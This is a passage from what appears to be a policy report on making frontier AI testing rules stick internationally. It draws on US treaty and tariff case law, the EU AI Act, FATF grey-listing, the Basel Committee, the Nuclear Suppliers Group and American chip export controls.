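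The constitutional problem with automatic updating came up in a dispute about the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, phases out the pesticide but lets the parties agree on exemptions for critical uses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over an American regulation for 2005, arguing that it broke conditions the parties had attached to the American exemption, including one about using existing stocks first. In August 2006, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". Federal courts could not enforce them, although 189 nations had agreed to them by consensus.

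The judges reasoned that if such decisions were law, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or would have let governments amend a treaty without the Senate. They thought either would raise serious constitutional problems, so they read the statute to avoid them. They therefore did not decide whether Congress could hand over such power if it said so clearly. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited".

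The ruling also didn't settle whether the United States had an international duty to follow the decisions. A lawyer who had served on the American delegation suggested in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) that the decisions could bind the country internationally even if its courts could not enforce them. The lawyer had never heard anyone suggest that they would entirely lack legal force.

Two years later, in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court faced the same gap between international and domestic law. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply. The justices accepted that the ruling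 created an international obligation, but held that it was not automatically domestic law because Congress had passed no statute to implement it. They also held that the president's memorandum could not turn it into domestic law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment?* explains. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, and the international court later found that the United States had breached the court's order to delay the execution.

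Applied to AI, *Medellín* means that a court would not stop the release of an American model without a domestic law that allowed it to, even if an international body found the model unsafe and the president agreed. A statute could solve this by requiring a federal regulator to consider the body's findings and then make its own decision. A statute that automatically adopted each new edition of the body's standards would invite a constitutional challenge and might leave developers unsure for years which edition applied.

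A president's AI agreement might also override state law. The Supreme Court has sometimes let a sole executive agreement do so, and in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) it struck down a California insurance law that conflicted with American foreign policy. Bradley and colleagues consider it conceivable that a court would extend this to a policy in a non-binding agreement. After *Medellín*, a court would probably be reluctant to go that far, but if one did, an international deal on AI could weaken a stricter state law without creating a federal rule to replace it.

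### What the tariff ruling leaves to a president

A president who could not get a testing law through Congress might try to use an older statute instead. In 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

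The ruling did not change the rest of the emergency act. After declaring a national emergency, a president may still block imports, exports and other transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. In principle, a president could ban Americans from dealing with a foreign developer that released untested models. But the act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, so it is a poor basis for regulating OpenAI or Anthropic at home. It also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a foreign chatbot company would surely invoke it too.

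Tariffs also remain available under other laws, as Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out:

- Section 232 of a 1962 trade act covers imports that threaten national security.
- Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers foreign trade practices that the government finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory.
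- Section 122 of the same 1974 act allows a surcharge of up to 15% for 150 days, to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems.

Trump turned to Section 122 immediately after the ruling. The Court of International Trade struck down the Section 122 tariffs by two votes to one, and the government appealed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's tariff defeats in court are Congress's shame* (2026). The tariffs were due to expire on 24 July anyway. Wiseman's *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (2026) reported that trade lawyers expected the administration to replace them under Section 301, which does not have Section 122's 150-day limit. The US trade representative then announced tariffs of 10% and 12.5% on most imports from 24 July, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*.

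A president can therefore still threaten tariffs against a country that refuses AI rules, but would have to fit the threat to a statute that Congress wrote for something else. A country's lack of a testing law is not obviously an unfair trade practice. (Export controls rest on separate statutes and give the president a freer hand.)

The ruling also suggests that using old statutes to regulate AI at home is legally risky. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts should demand clear authorisation from Congress before accepting a president's claim to a new power of great economic importance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Three more thought it unnecessary but still ruled against the president on an ordinary reading of the text. A company could use both arguments to challenge a licensing scheme based on a vague older law.

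President Biden's experience shows how little a president can achieve by executive order. In October 2023 he issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests to the government. The order did not let officials block a release, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The European Union, Britain and China

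Other governments divide these powers differently, so the same memorandum may be easy to sign in one capital and difficult in another.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates most of the EU's international agreements. The Council, where the member governments sit, must authorise any binding agreement, and the European Parliament must usually consent. A non-binding agreement doesn't have to go through that procedure, but it still needs the Council's approval. In 2013 the Commission signed a non-binding text with Switzerland, about Swiss payments to newer EU members, without that approval. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision to sign in 2016 because deciding the EU's policy was the Council's job. The Commission's AI Office could probably agree on technical details with foreign institutes, but it would need the Council's approval before endorsing a new AI body.

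The EU has less need of an agreement because its domestic law already reaches foreign developers. The AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will;
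2. evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks it finds;
3. report serious incidents without undue delay;
4. protect the model against theft and cyberattack.

A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The act lets the Commission restrict a model, have it withdrawn from the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

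The AI Act, however, is weaker than the testing rule in the 2026 proposals. It mostly leaves evaluation to the developer and does not require a certificate from an outside laboratory before release. It excludes research before a model reaches the market, as well as military and national security uses. A company can also avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe, though that means giving up a very large market.

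Britain's government can sign a treaty without a vote in Parliament. Under a 2010 law, it must normally lay the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. The law does not cover memoranda of understanding. Government guidance tells departments to send drafts of these to the Foreign Office for clearance, but the government does not usually publish the final texts. A House of Lords committee asked in 2021 to see the significant ones, and the first Rwanda memorandum, signed in 2022, revived the dispute. A British minister could therefore join an AI body quickly by memorandum. But neither a memorandum nor a ratified treaty changes British law by itself, so compulsory testing of AI systems would need an act of Parliament or a power that Parliament had already granted.

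In China, the State Council, or cabinet, concludes treaties, and the legislature's standing committee ratifies the important ones, including any that conflict with existing Chinese law. This procedure is rarely an obstacle once the Communist Party leadership has decided, as the quick ratification of the WAICO Agreement suggests. China also has its own form of pre-release review. Under rules from 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services can influence public opinion. The rules cover foreign services offered in mainland China, and regulators can have noncompliant ones blocked. But the assessment mainly concerns forbidden content, including political content, and would not satisfy a foreign government worried about biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

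### Parallel laws that wait for each other

The United States, the EU and China could each pass the same testing law without promising each other anything. Each might worry that its own companies would bear the cost while the others delayed, so the three laws could contain a trigger:

> **Section 1.** No developer may release a frontier model to users in this territory until an accredited laboratory has tested it under the 2027 edition of the Common Test Manual.
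>
> **Section 2.** Section 1 takes effect on the first day of the third month after the government certifies that the other two legislatures have enacted the same requirement.
>
> **Section 3.** The government may suspend Section 1 if either of the other two laws ceases to apply.

The word "enacted" in Section 2 matters because if each law could take effect only after the other two were in force, none ever would. The trigger has to be a step each legislature can take without waiting for the others, so that the last one to act starts the process for all three. The governments would also need to issue their certificates at about the same time for the laws to begin together.

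American courts would probably accept a trigger of this kind. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose tariffs he found unfair. Congress had set the policy, and the president only had to decide whether the conditions for applying it were met.

Reciprocal laws have also spread rules internationally. In 1984 Congress gave computer chip layouts legal protection, which it extended to foreign designers if their countries offered similar protection or were making progress toward it. Japan passed a comparable law in 1985, and the European Community told its members to do the same in 1986. A 1989 treaty on the subject has never entered into force, though a 1994 trade treaty took over most of its content. The case is encouraging, but chip protection was easier to spread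 than AI testing would be, because each country's chip makers gained valuable protection abroad when their government joined. A testing law is mainly a burden, except to the extent that it restrains competitors.

Section 1 binds any developer, domestic or foreign, that wants users in the territory, but it doesn't bind any of the three governments to keep the law.

Suppose Congress repeals the American law in 2029. An American developer could then release an untested model at home, though still not in Europe or China. The United States would have broken no promise, so the other two could only decide whether to suspend their own laws under Section 3. If they did, one repeal would have ended testing everywhere. If they kept their laws, their users would still have some protection, but their developers would complain that American rivals could reach the American market sooner. Section 3 says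 "may" because automatic suspension would let any one legislature stop all three laws from applying.

A government could also undermine an AI testing law without repealing it, by declining to enforce it or by accrediting laboratories that pass everything. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay while he sought a buyer. If a government treated a testing law this way, the others would have to judge whether the testing law had "ceased to apply" while it was still on the books. American officials would find that especially hard to judge in China, where the regulator publishes little about individual assessments.

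If a treaty backed the three laws, Congress could still repeal the testing requirement, and developers could still rely on the repeal, because a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in US courts. The difference is that the United States would then be in breach of the treaty.

A president could make a smaller promise without Congress. In a short executive agreement, the three governments could promise to tell each other when a repeal bill advances or enforcement stops, and to meet before any of them suspends its law. Since the executive branch can do all of that itself, the agreement would have a stronger constitutional basis than a promise to keep the testing law, which only Congress can fulfil.

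## How do finance bodies without a treaty get states to change their laws?

Parallel laws last longer when somebody outside the country notices that one of them has lapsed. In finance, two bodies without a founding treaty monitor countries in this way. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reviews how well countries fight money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) and publishes a list of those that do it badly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules on how much capital banks must hold and grades its members on how faithfully they adopt them. Neither body can give governments orders, but FATF has got dozens of parliaments to pass laws they had been slow to pass. The Basel Committee has had more trouble, especially with its largest members.

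### How the G7 created FATF

The G7 leaders created FATF in a few lines of the communiqué from their Paris summit in July 1989 (The American Presidency Project). Among other measures against the drug trade, they resolved to "convene a financial action task force" of summit participants and other interested countries, and asked for a report by April 1990. According to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, experts from 15 countries took part and finished on time. In nine months, they had produced forty recommendations, a draft of what became the world standard.

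The leaders had intended FATF to be temporary, but ministers kept renewing it and made it open-ended only in 2019. Its *Mandate* (2019) states that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", but member countries "commit" in it to implement the recommendations in full, to let other members review them and to have the results published. The members decide by consensus.

Governments still take care not to create legal duties through FATF. Before the ministers met in Washington in April 2026, EU governments used a two-day written procedure to authorise the European Commission to sign the meeting's declaration as a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026). In FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026), the ministers again promised to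 submit their countries to "rigorous, consistent and risk-based peer assessments".

The recommendations tell governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers, and set up an agency to receive reports of suspicious payments. Governments must also be able to find out who really owns a company. Recommendation 36 asks countries to join four treaties, including the one on terrorist financing. The body that issued the recommendations has therefore helped bring states into several treaties, although it has no treaty of its own.

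FATF can change its standard without waiting for ratifications. In October 2018 it extended the recommendations to cryptocurrency businesses, but national laws followed much more slowly. At their meeting in October 2026, the members were still trying to speed up adoption in the countries where those businesses matter most, according to Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026).

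FATF has only 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Nine regional bodies extend its standard to other countries by endorsing FATF's recommendations and reviewing their own members by FATF's method. Together, FATF and these bodies cover more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF. A country gains little by staying out, because FATF can examine it for refusing to take part.

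### Review by other governments

FATF calls its peer reviews "mutual evaluations". A review normally runs as follows:

1. The government describes its laws and sends in statistics and examples of cases.
2. A team of officials from other countries, including prosecutors and bank supervisors, visits for about two weeks. They interview ministries, police, banks and others.
3. The team grades the country's laws against each of the 40 recommendations. It separately grades how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money.
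4. The members debate the report, adopt it and publish it.

A country with poor grades usually gets a year to improve. In the last round of reviews, failing 20 of the 40 recommendations was enough to start this process. If the country does not improve enough, FATF puts it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and the government promises to complete an action plan by agreed dates.

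The "black list" is for the most serious cases. FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks to business with the listed countries, or in the worst cases to take countermeasures. At the end of October 2026 the list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF called for countermeasures against the first two, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

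### South Africa, from review to delisting

FATF also lists its own members. Assessors visited South Africa, a member since 2003, in October and November 2019, and their report came out in October 2021. The country failed 20 recommendations and scored no better than "moderate" on any of the 11 outcomes. The authorities had done little to pursue the money laundering connected with "state capture", the looting of public bodies under President Jacob Zuma, and they often could not find out who owned a company.

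In August 2022, with its one-year grace period nearly over, South Africa's government introduced a bill to amend five statutes, including those on companies, trusts and charities. President Cyril Ramaphosa signed it in December, along with an act that tightened the law on terrorist financing. FATF grey-listed the country anyway on 24 February 2023, and the government agreed to an action plan with 22 items. Many of these concerned enforcement, such as a requirement to show a sustained rise in investigations of complex money laundering.

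South African companies had to start reporting their real owners to the state registry in May 2023. In June 2025 FATF found South Africa's action plan substantially complete, and a team visited in July to check. The country left FATF's grey list on 24 October 2025. The main statute had taken about four months to pass, but the government then needed almost three years to show it was enforcing the new rules.

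### Why a list without legal force has effects

The pressure on a grey-listed country comes from banks, regulators and lenders that use FATF's list for their own purposes. FATF does not ask anyone to punish these countries, and when FATF (2026) updated the list in June, it repeated that it does not call for extra checks on them.

The strongest pressure on a listed country to change its laws comes through banks. A small bank in Nairobi that wants to send dollars abroad needs an account with a larger bank, usually one that can clear dollars in New York. American authorities fine these larger banks heavily if they handle dirty money. HSBC, for example, agreed to pay $1.9 billion in 2012, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. A large bank therefore has good reason to ask more questions of customers in a listed country, charge them more, or close their accounts.

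Some national laws tie banks' duties directly to an international body's list of countries. Under the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, American banks must apply extra checks to accounts they hold for certain foreign banks. These include banks licensed in a country that an international body has designated as non-cooperative, provided that the American representative to that body agreed. Congress gave legal effect to an international list but kept an American veto, which avoids much of the constitutional problem that worried the judges in the methyl bromide case. In January 2024 Britain went further and defined high-risk countries by FATF's current lists, so that a new listing automatically triggered extra checks. The EU keeps its own list but mostly follows FATF's.

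Regulators also pass the lists on to firms, with advice. *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), from the Securities Commission of The Bahamas, encourages firms to consider grey-listing in their risk assessments, while acknowledging that FATF does not ask for extra checks. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, tells firms to keep up with both lists.

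The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank assess countries against the same standard. The IMF's 2019 loan programme for Pakistan included measures to help the country leave the grey list. In resolutions of 2005 and 2019, the Security Council "strongly urges" all states to implement the recommendations. This wording does not create a duty, but it makes it harder for a government to dismiss the standard as the rule of a rich countries' club.

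After FATF published its first list, of 15 jurisdictions, in June 2000, the G7 governments issued coordinated advisories to their own banks (*News Release 2001-062*, 2001). FATF threatened the Philippines, which was on the list, with countermeasures from 30 September 2001. The Philippine president signed the country's first law against money laundering on 29 September.

### How much does a listing cost?

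*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Countries often have other problems around the time they are listed, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a machine-learning method, to choose which other influences to control for from a long list that included economic growth and American interest rates.

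The 7.6% loss is a share of quarterly GDP, so it equals about 2% of annual GDP if it lasts one quarter. In a separate analysis of the quarters around each listing, the researchers found that inflows fell sharply and then recovered.

Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. Kida and Paetzold review five earlier studies, by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, by Balakina and colleagues, by Collin and colleagues, and by Julia Morse, a political scientist. A newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, also compares flows just before and after FATF publishes its decisions.

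| Study | What it examined | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle (2009) | Bank flows, 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect |
| Farias and de Almeida (2014) | Foreign direct investment, 36 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2000–2006 | Down 0.3–0.4 percentage points of GDP |
| Balakina and colleagues (2016) | Bank flows, 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on net flows or inflows; some rise in outflows |
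| Collin and colleagues (2016) | Payments through the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments to listed countries |
| Morse (2019) | Bank inflows, 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Down about 15–16% |
| Kida and Paetzold (2021) | All capital inflows, 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* | Banking and capital inflows | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

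The studies measure different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The last two are the closest match, and the newer estimate is at most about a third of the older one. The newer estimate may be somewhat too low, because banks that have read a bad evaluation can cut their business before the listing, and a comparison around the announcement misses that part of the effect. Kida and Paetzold's estimate may be too high if their controls missed some of the trouble that accompanies a listing. A listing probably reduces inflows modestly, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

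Listing by FATF has a clearer effect on legislation. Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF recommends. In her account, banks and investors reduce their business with a listed country, and local businesses then press the government to comply. Some of the effect could also come from the action plan, in which the government has promised specific reforms by fixed dates.

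Fear of economic damage can push states to comply even where the losses turn out to be small. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a La Trobe University study for Germany's development agency, reports that people have used warnings about such damage as a "strategic tool" for compliance. In some countries, businesses and civil society groups used the threat to pressure the government.

Listing works badly on governments that have little left to lose or little capacity to act. Iran has been under heavy American sanctions for years and remains on the black list. Haiti, which has been on the grey list since 2021 during a collapse of public order, has missed every deadline in its plan, as has Cameroon. Vietnam joined the grey list in 2023 and was still on it in October 2026, when FATF put it on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast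 and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

### New laws, but perhaps not less crime

Governments have evidently found it easier to pass the laws FATF recommends than to make them work. In 2022 FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws under its 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. In the same report, 97% of the countries assessed had only low or moderate grades for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice.

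The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients follow FATF's standard, which requires them to identify the real owner. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. In nearly half the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens, which had been under the most pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Mentioning the international rules in the email did not make firms more likely to follow them.

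Nobody knows whether FATF has reduced money laundering, because launderers hide what they do and there is no good baseline from before 1990. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, which suggests that most criminals keep their profits.

Since 2013, FATF has tried to close the gap by grading practice as well as law. In June 2026 it credited Monaco with reforms that included more requests to foreign countries to seize criminal assets, more staff for the agency that receives suspicious-payment reports, and more investigating judges. HelloMonaco's *Principality Secures Exit from FATF Grey List* (2026) reports that Monaco left the grey list on 30 October 2026, about two years after joining it. Reforms like these are better signs of enforcement than a new statute, but they don't show how much crime the enforcement prevents.

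### The Basel Committee and its largest members

The central bank governors of ten leading economies created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, disrupted payments abroad. Its members are now central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members promise to put the committee's standards into their own rules by an agreed date, but legislatures or regulators then decide whether to do so.

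Since 2012, the Basel Committee has had teams from other members compare each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text, and it has published the grades. In December 2014 it found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. EU law let banks hold less capital than Basel required against some derivatives and loans to small businesses. The EU kept both exceptions when it next revised its rules.

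Delays are also common. The members agreed on the last part of Basel III, their response to the 2008 financial crisis, in December 2017. They set a start date of January 2022, then moved it to 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of the package from January 2025 but repeatedly postponed the rules on trading risks, and Britain chose January 2027. American regulators did not publish a proposal until July 2023. Banks campaigned hard against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced that much of it would change.

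The main pressure on members of the Basel Committee is embarrassment, along with investors' general preference for well-capitalised banks. The committee has no grey list, and a large European bank does not lose access to New York's financial markets because the EU softened a capital formula. These pressures were enough for members to adopt most of the Basel III rules agreed in 2010, soon after the financial crisis. They were less effective once the crisis had receded and banks were lobbying for lighter rules.

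### Who writes the rules, and who pays for them

FATF's 40 members write rules that about 160 other jurisdictions must follow or risk being listed. Politics can affect who gets listed. According to press reports at the time, the United States and its allies pushed for Pakistan's grey-listing in 2018, and it went ahead after China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on its grey or black list since the invasion, despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

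FATF replies that the regional bodies take part in its meetings and help to develop the standards. In October 2024 it also changed how it chooses countries for listing, and it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and those it does review get two years to improve instead of one. Even after these changes, non-members have no vote on a listing.

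The second common complaint is that banks overreact. They can be fined heavily for keeping a criminal's account but rarely for closing a legitimate customer's, so cutting off a whole country or type of customer can be the cheapest option. Charities that work in war zones are badly affected. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, two thirds of US non-profits working abroad reported problems with their banks.

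Governments have also used the standard as an excuse for repression. After the September 2001 attacks, FATF described charities as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to FATF. The law let the interior ministry suspend the leaders of charities under investigation for terrorism. Human rights groups pointed out that Turkish prosecutors bring such charges very freely.

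FATF stopped calling charities "particularly vulnerable" in 2016, and in 2023 it told governments to concentrate on the few charities at real risk. Its action plans now reflect this. Kenya's, for instance, requires the country to rewrite its oversight of charities so that it does "not disrupt or discourage" their legitimate work. FATF also warns banks and governments that its standards "do not envisage derisking", which means cutting off entire classes of customers. In 2025 the British government announced that it would stop requiring extra checks for countries that are only on the grey list.

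Britain's change may affect banks more than FATF's warnings do, because banks respond to the national regulators who can fine them. A body that relies on others for enforcement has little control over how strict that enforcement is.

### What an AI body could copy

FATF reviews governments and leaves them to inspect individual banks. An AI body could do the same, which would avoid much of the trouble over access to secret models. Reviewers could ask whether a country's law requires testing before release, whether the regulator employs people who can judge the results, and whether it has ever delayed a model's release. They could answer most of these questions from statutes, interviews and case files.

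Grading the results would be much harder. FATF's assessors can count prosecutions and confiscations, but the worst AI accidents should be rare, so a clean record could reflect either good regulation or luck. There is also less agreement on what makes a good test. The national AI institutes found in their joint exercises that small differences in method can change the outcome, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a regulator had done its job.

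An AI body would have few qualified reviewers. FATF can draw on a large pool of officials who understand the work because almost every country has banks and prosecutors, but few countries have frontier AI developers or officials who have supervised one. American and Chinese officials would have to review each other's countries, and both governments would probably exclude their national security projects. The timetable would also have to change, because FATF's new cycle takes six years and a frontier model can be out of date within months. An AI body could ask for a short report every few months and save full reviews for countries whose laws or leading companies had changed.

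The Basel Committee's experience suggests that peer review would also need economic pressure to back it up. AI has no exact equivalent of the dollar banking system. The most obvious candidate is the supply of advanced chips, which a few countries control. But banks already had a legal duty to assess their customers' risk, and feared large fines, so they could use a list of risky countries immediately. Governments would first have to give a similar duty to the companies that sell chips and computing power. Even then, a supplier could not take back a chip it had sold or a model whose weights people had downloaded, whereas a bank can stop a customer's payments on any day.

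The larger problem is that FATF has most influence over countries that depend on American and European banks, and much less over the United States. In 2016 FATF gave the United States a failing grade for its rules on identifying company owners. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American-formed companies from reporting. The United States has not been on the grey list, while South Africa had to build a similar register of company owners to get off it.

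Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, the countries best able to ignore a bad review. A body modelled on FATF could probably stop a smaller country from becoming a haven for developers who want to avoid testing, but it would have much less power over these two.

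## Can the countries that supply chips and models bind the rest?

A government that sells something other countries badly need can attach conditions to the sale without a treaty. Exporters of nuclear equipment have coordinated their conditions since the 1970s. The United States and a few allies are in a similar position with advanced chips and, to a lesser degree, with AI models. Conditions on chip sales could therefore provide the economic pressure that an AI body modelled on FATF would otherwise lack.

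### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London the next year to agree on what they would sell and to whom. Their group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It has no founding treaty. It also has no secretariat, so Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork.

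The group controls exports in four steps:

1. The members agree by consensus on lists of items, such as reactor parts and enrichment equipment, and on conditions for selling them.
2. Each government puts the lists into its own export control law, which makes it an offence to ship a listed item without a licence.
3. A company that wants to export a listed item applies for a licence, and officials check the buyer and the stated use.
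4. A government that refuses a licence for certain items tells the other members, who agree not to approve essentially the same sale without consulting it.

The last step keeps a buyer from simply trying the next supplier. The rules bind the people involved in quite different ways:

| Who | What binds them | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting company | Its own country's licensing law | Fines, prison or loss of the right to export |
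| Supplier government | A political commitment to the other members | Complaints from the other members |
| Buyer | Licence conditions and a signed promise about the end use | No further supplies, or a place on a blacklist |
| Buyer's government | Nothing, unless it gives an assurance or signs a treaty to get the goods | An end to supplies, and a legal claim if the promise was binding |

The buyer's government often signs an agreement. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to sell reactors and similar items only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Countries accept those inspections by treaty, so the group has pushed its customers into treaty commitments even though it has no treaty of its own.

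In 2008 the United States asked the group for an exception for India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military reactors closed to inspectors. Every member had to agree, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out until India's foreign minister restated his country's moratorium on nuclear tests. The group approved the exception on 6 September, and France and the United States both signed nuclear deals with India within five weeks.

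Critics saw this as proof that a powerful member can change the rules for a favoured customer. But the United States asked for the group's permission when it could have ignored the guidelines. One reason was that Congress had made the group's consent a condition of the deal in 2006, which turned a political commitment between governments into a legal requirement for the president.

Other members have been less careful. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to an Indian nuclear plant, although nearly all the other members thought this broke the guidelines. China later helped build more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by a deal it had made before joining the group. The other governments could do little but object.

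### What the Wassenaar members did when Russia blocked them

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on conventional weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It began in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its founding document makes each export decision the "sole responsibility of each Participating State". Its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, was also without a treaty but was much stricter, since any member could veto another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Members accepted the veto because they largely agreed on who the enemy was.

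Wassenaar's members also change their control lists by consensus. Russia has blocked most new controls since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, including controls on technology its opponents want to keep from it.

The other members got around the deadlock by using their national control lists. From 2023, Spain, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and others added very similar new items to these lists, including quantum computers and some chip-making equipment. The United States followed in September 2024. As an incentive to adopt equivalent controls, it lets American companies ship many of these items without a licence to countries that have done so. A year later the European Commission added blocked items to the EU's common list.

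A testing rule for AI could spread in the same way. A few supplier countries would adopt it, and each would make licences easier for countries that copied it. This would not require Russia's or China's consent. But the controls outside Wassenaar have no common text that one government can hold another to, and any government can drop an item when its exporters complain.

### American controls on advanced chips

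Only a few companies can make the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company that is the only commercial maker of the most advanced kind.

The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The main test multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 chip does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. In 2023 the department extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

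American law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. TSMC therefore has to follow American rules on some sales from Taiwan, although Taiwan has made no treaty promise to enforce them. For chip-making machines, the US government relied more on persuasion. It reached an unpublished understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023, and both then restricted exports of the machines under their own laws.

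The Biden administration tried to turn these controls into a worldwide system. A rule it issued in January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced quotas, though a government could raise its quota by aligning its export controls and security rules with Washington's.
- China, Russia and about twenty other countries could buy almost nothing.

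The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The administration objected that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

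Individual deals have replaced it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Such licence terms could also require a buyer to have its models tested before release.

Policy toward China has loosened as well. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than three times the threshold score, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

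### The order that took two models offline

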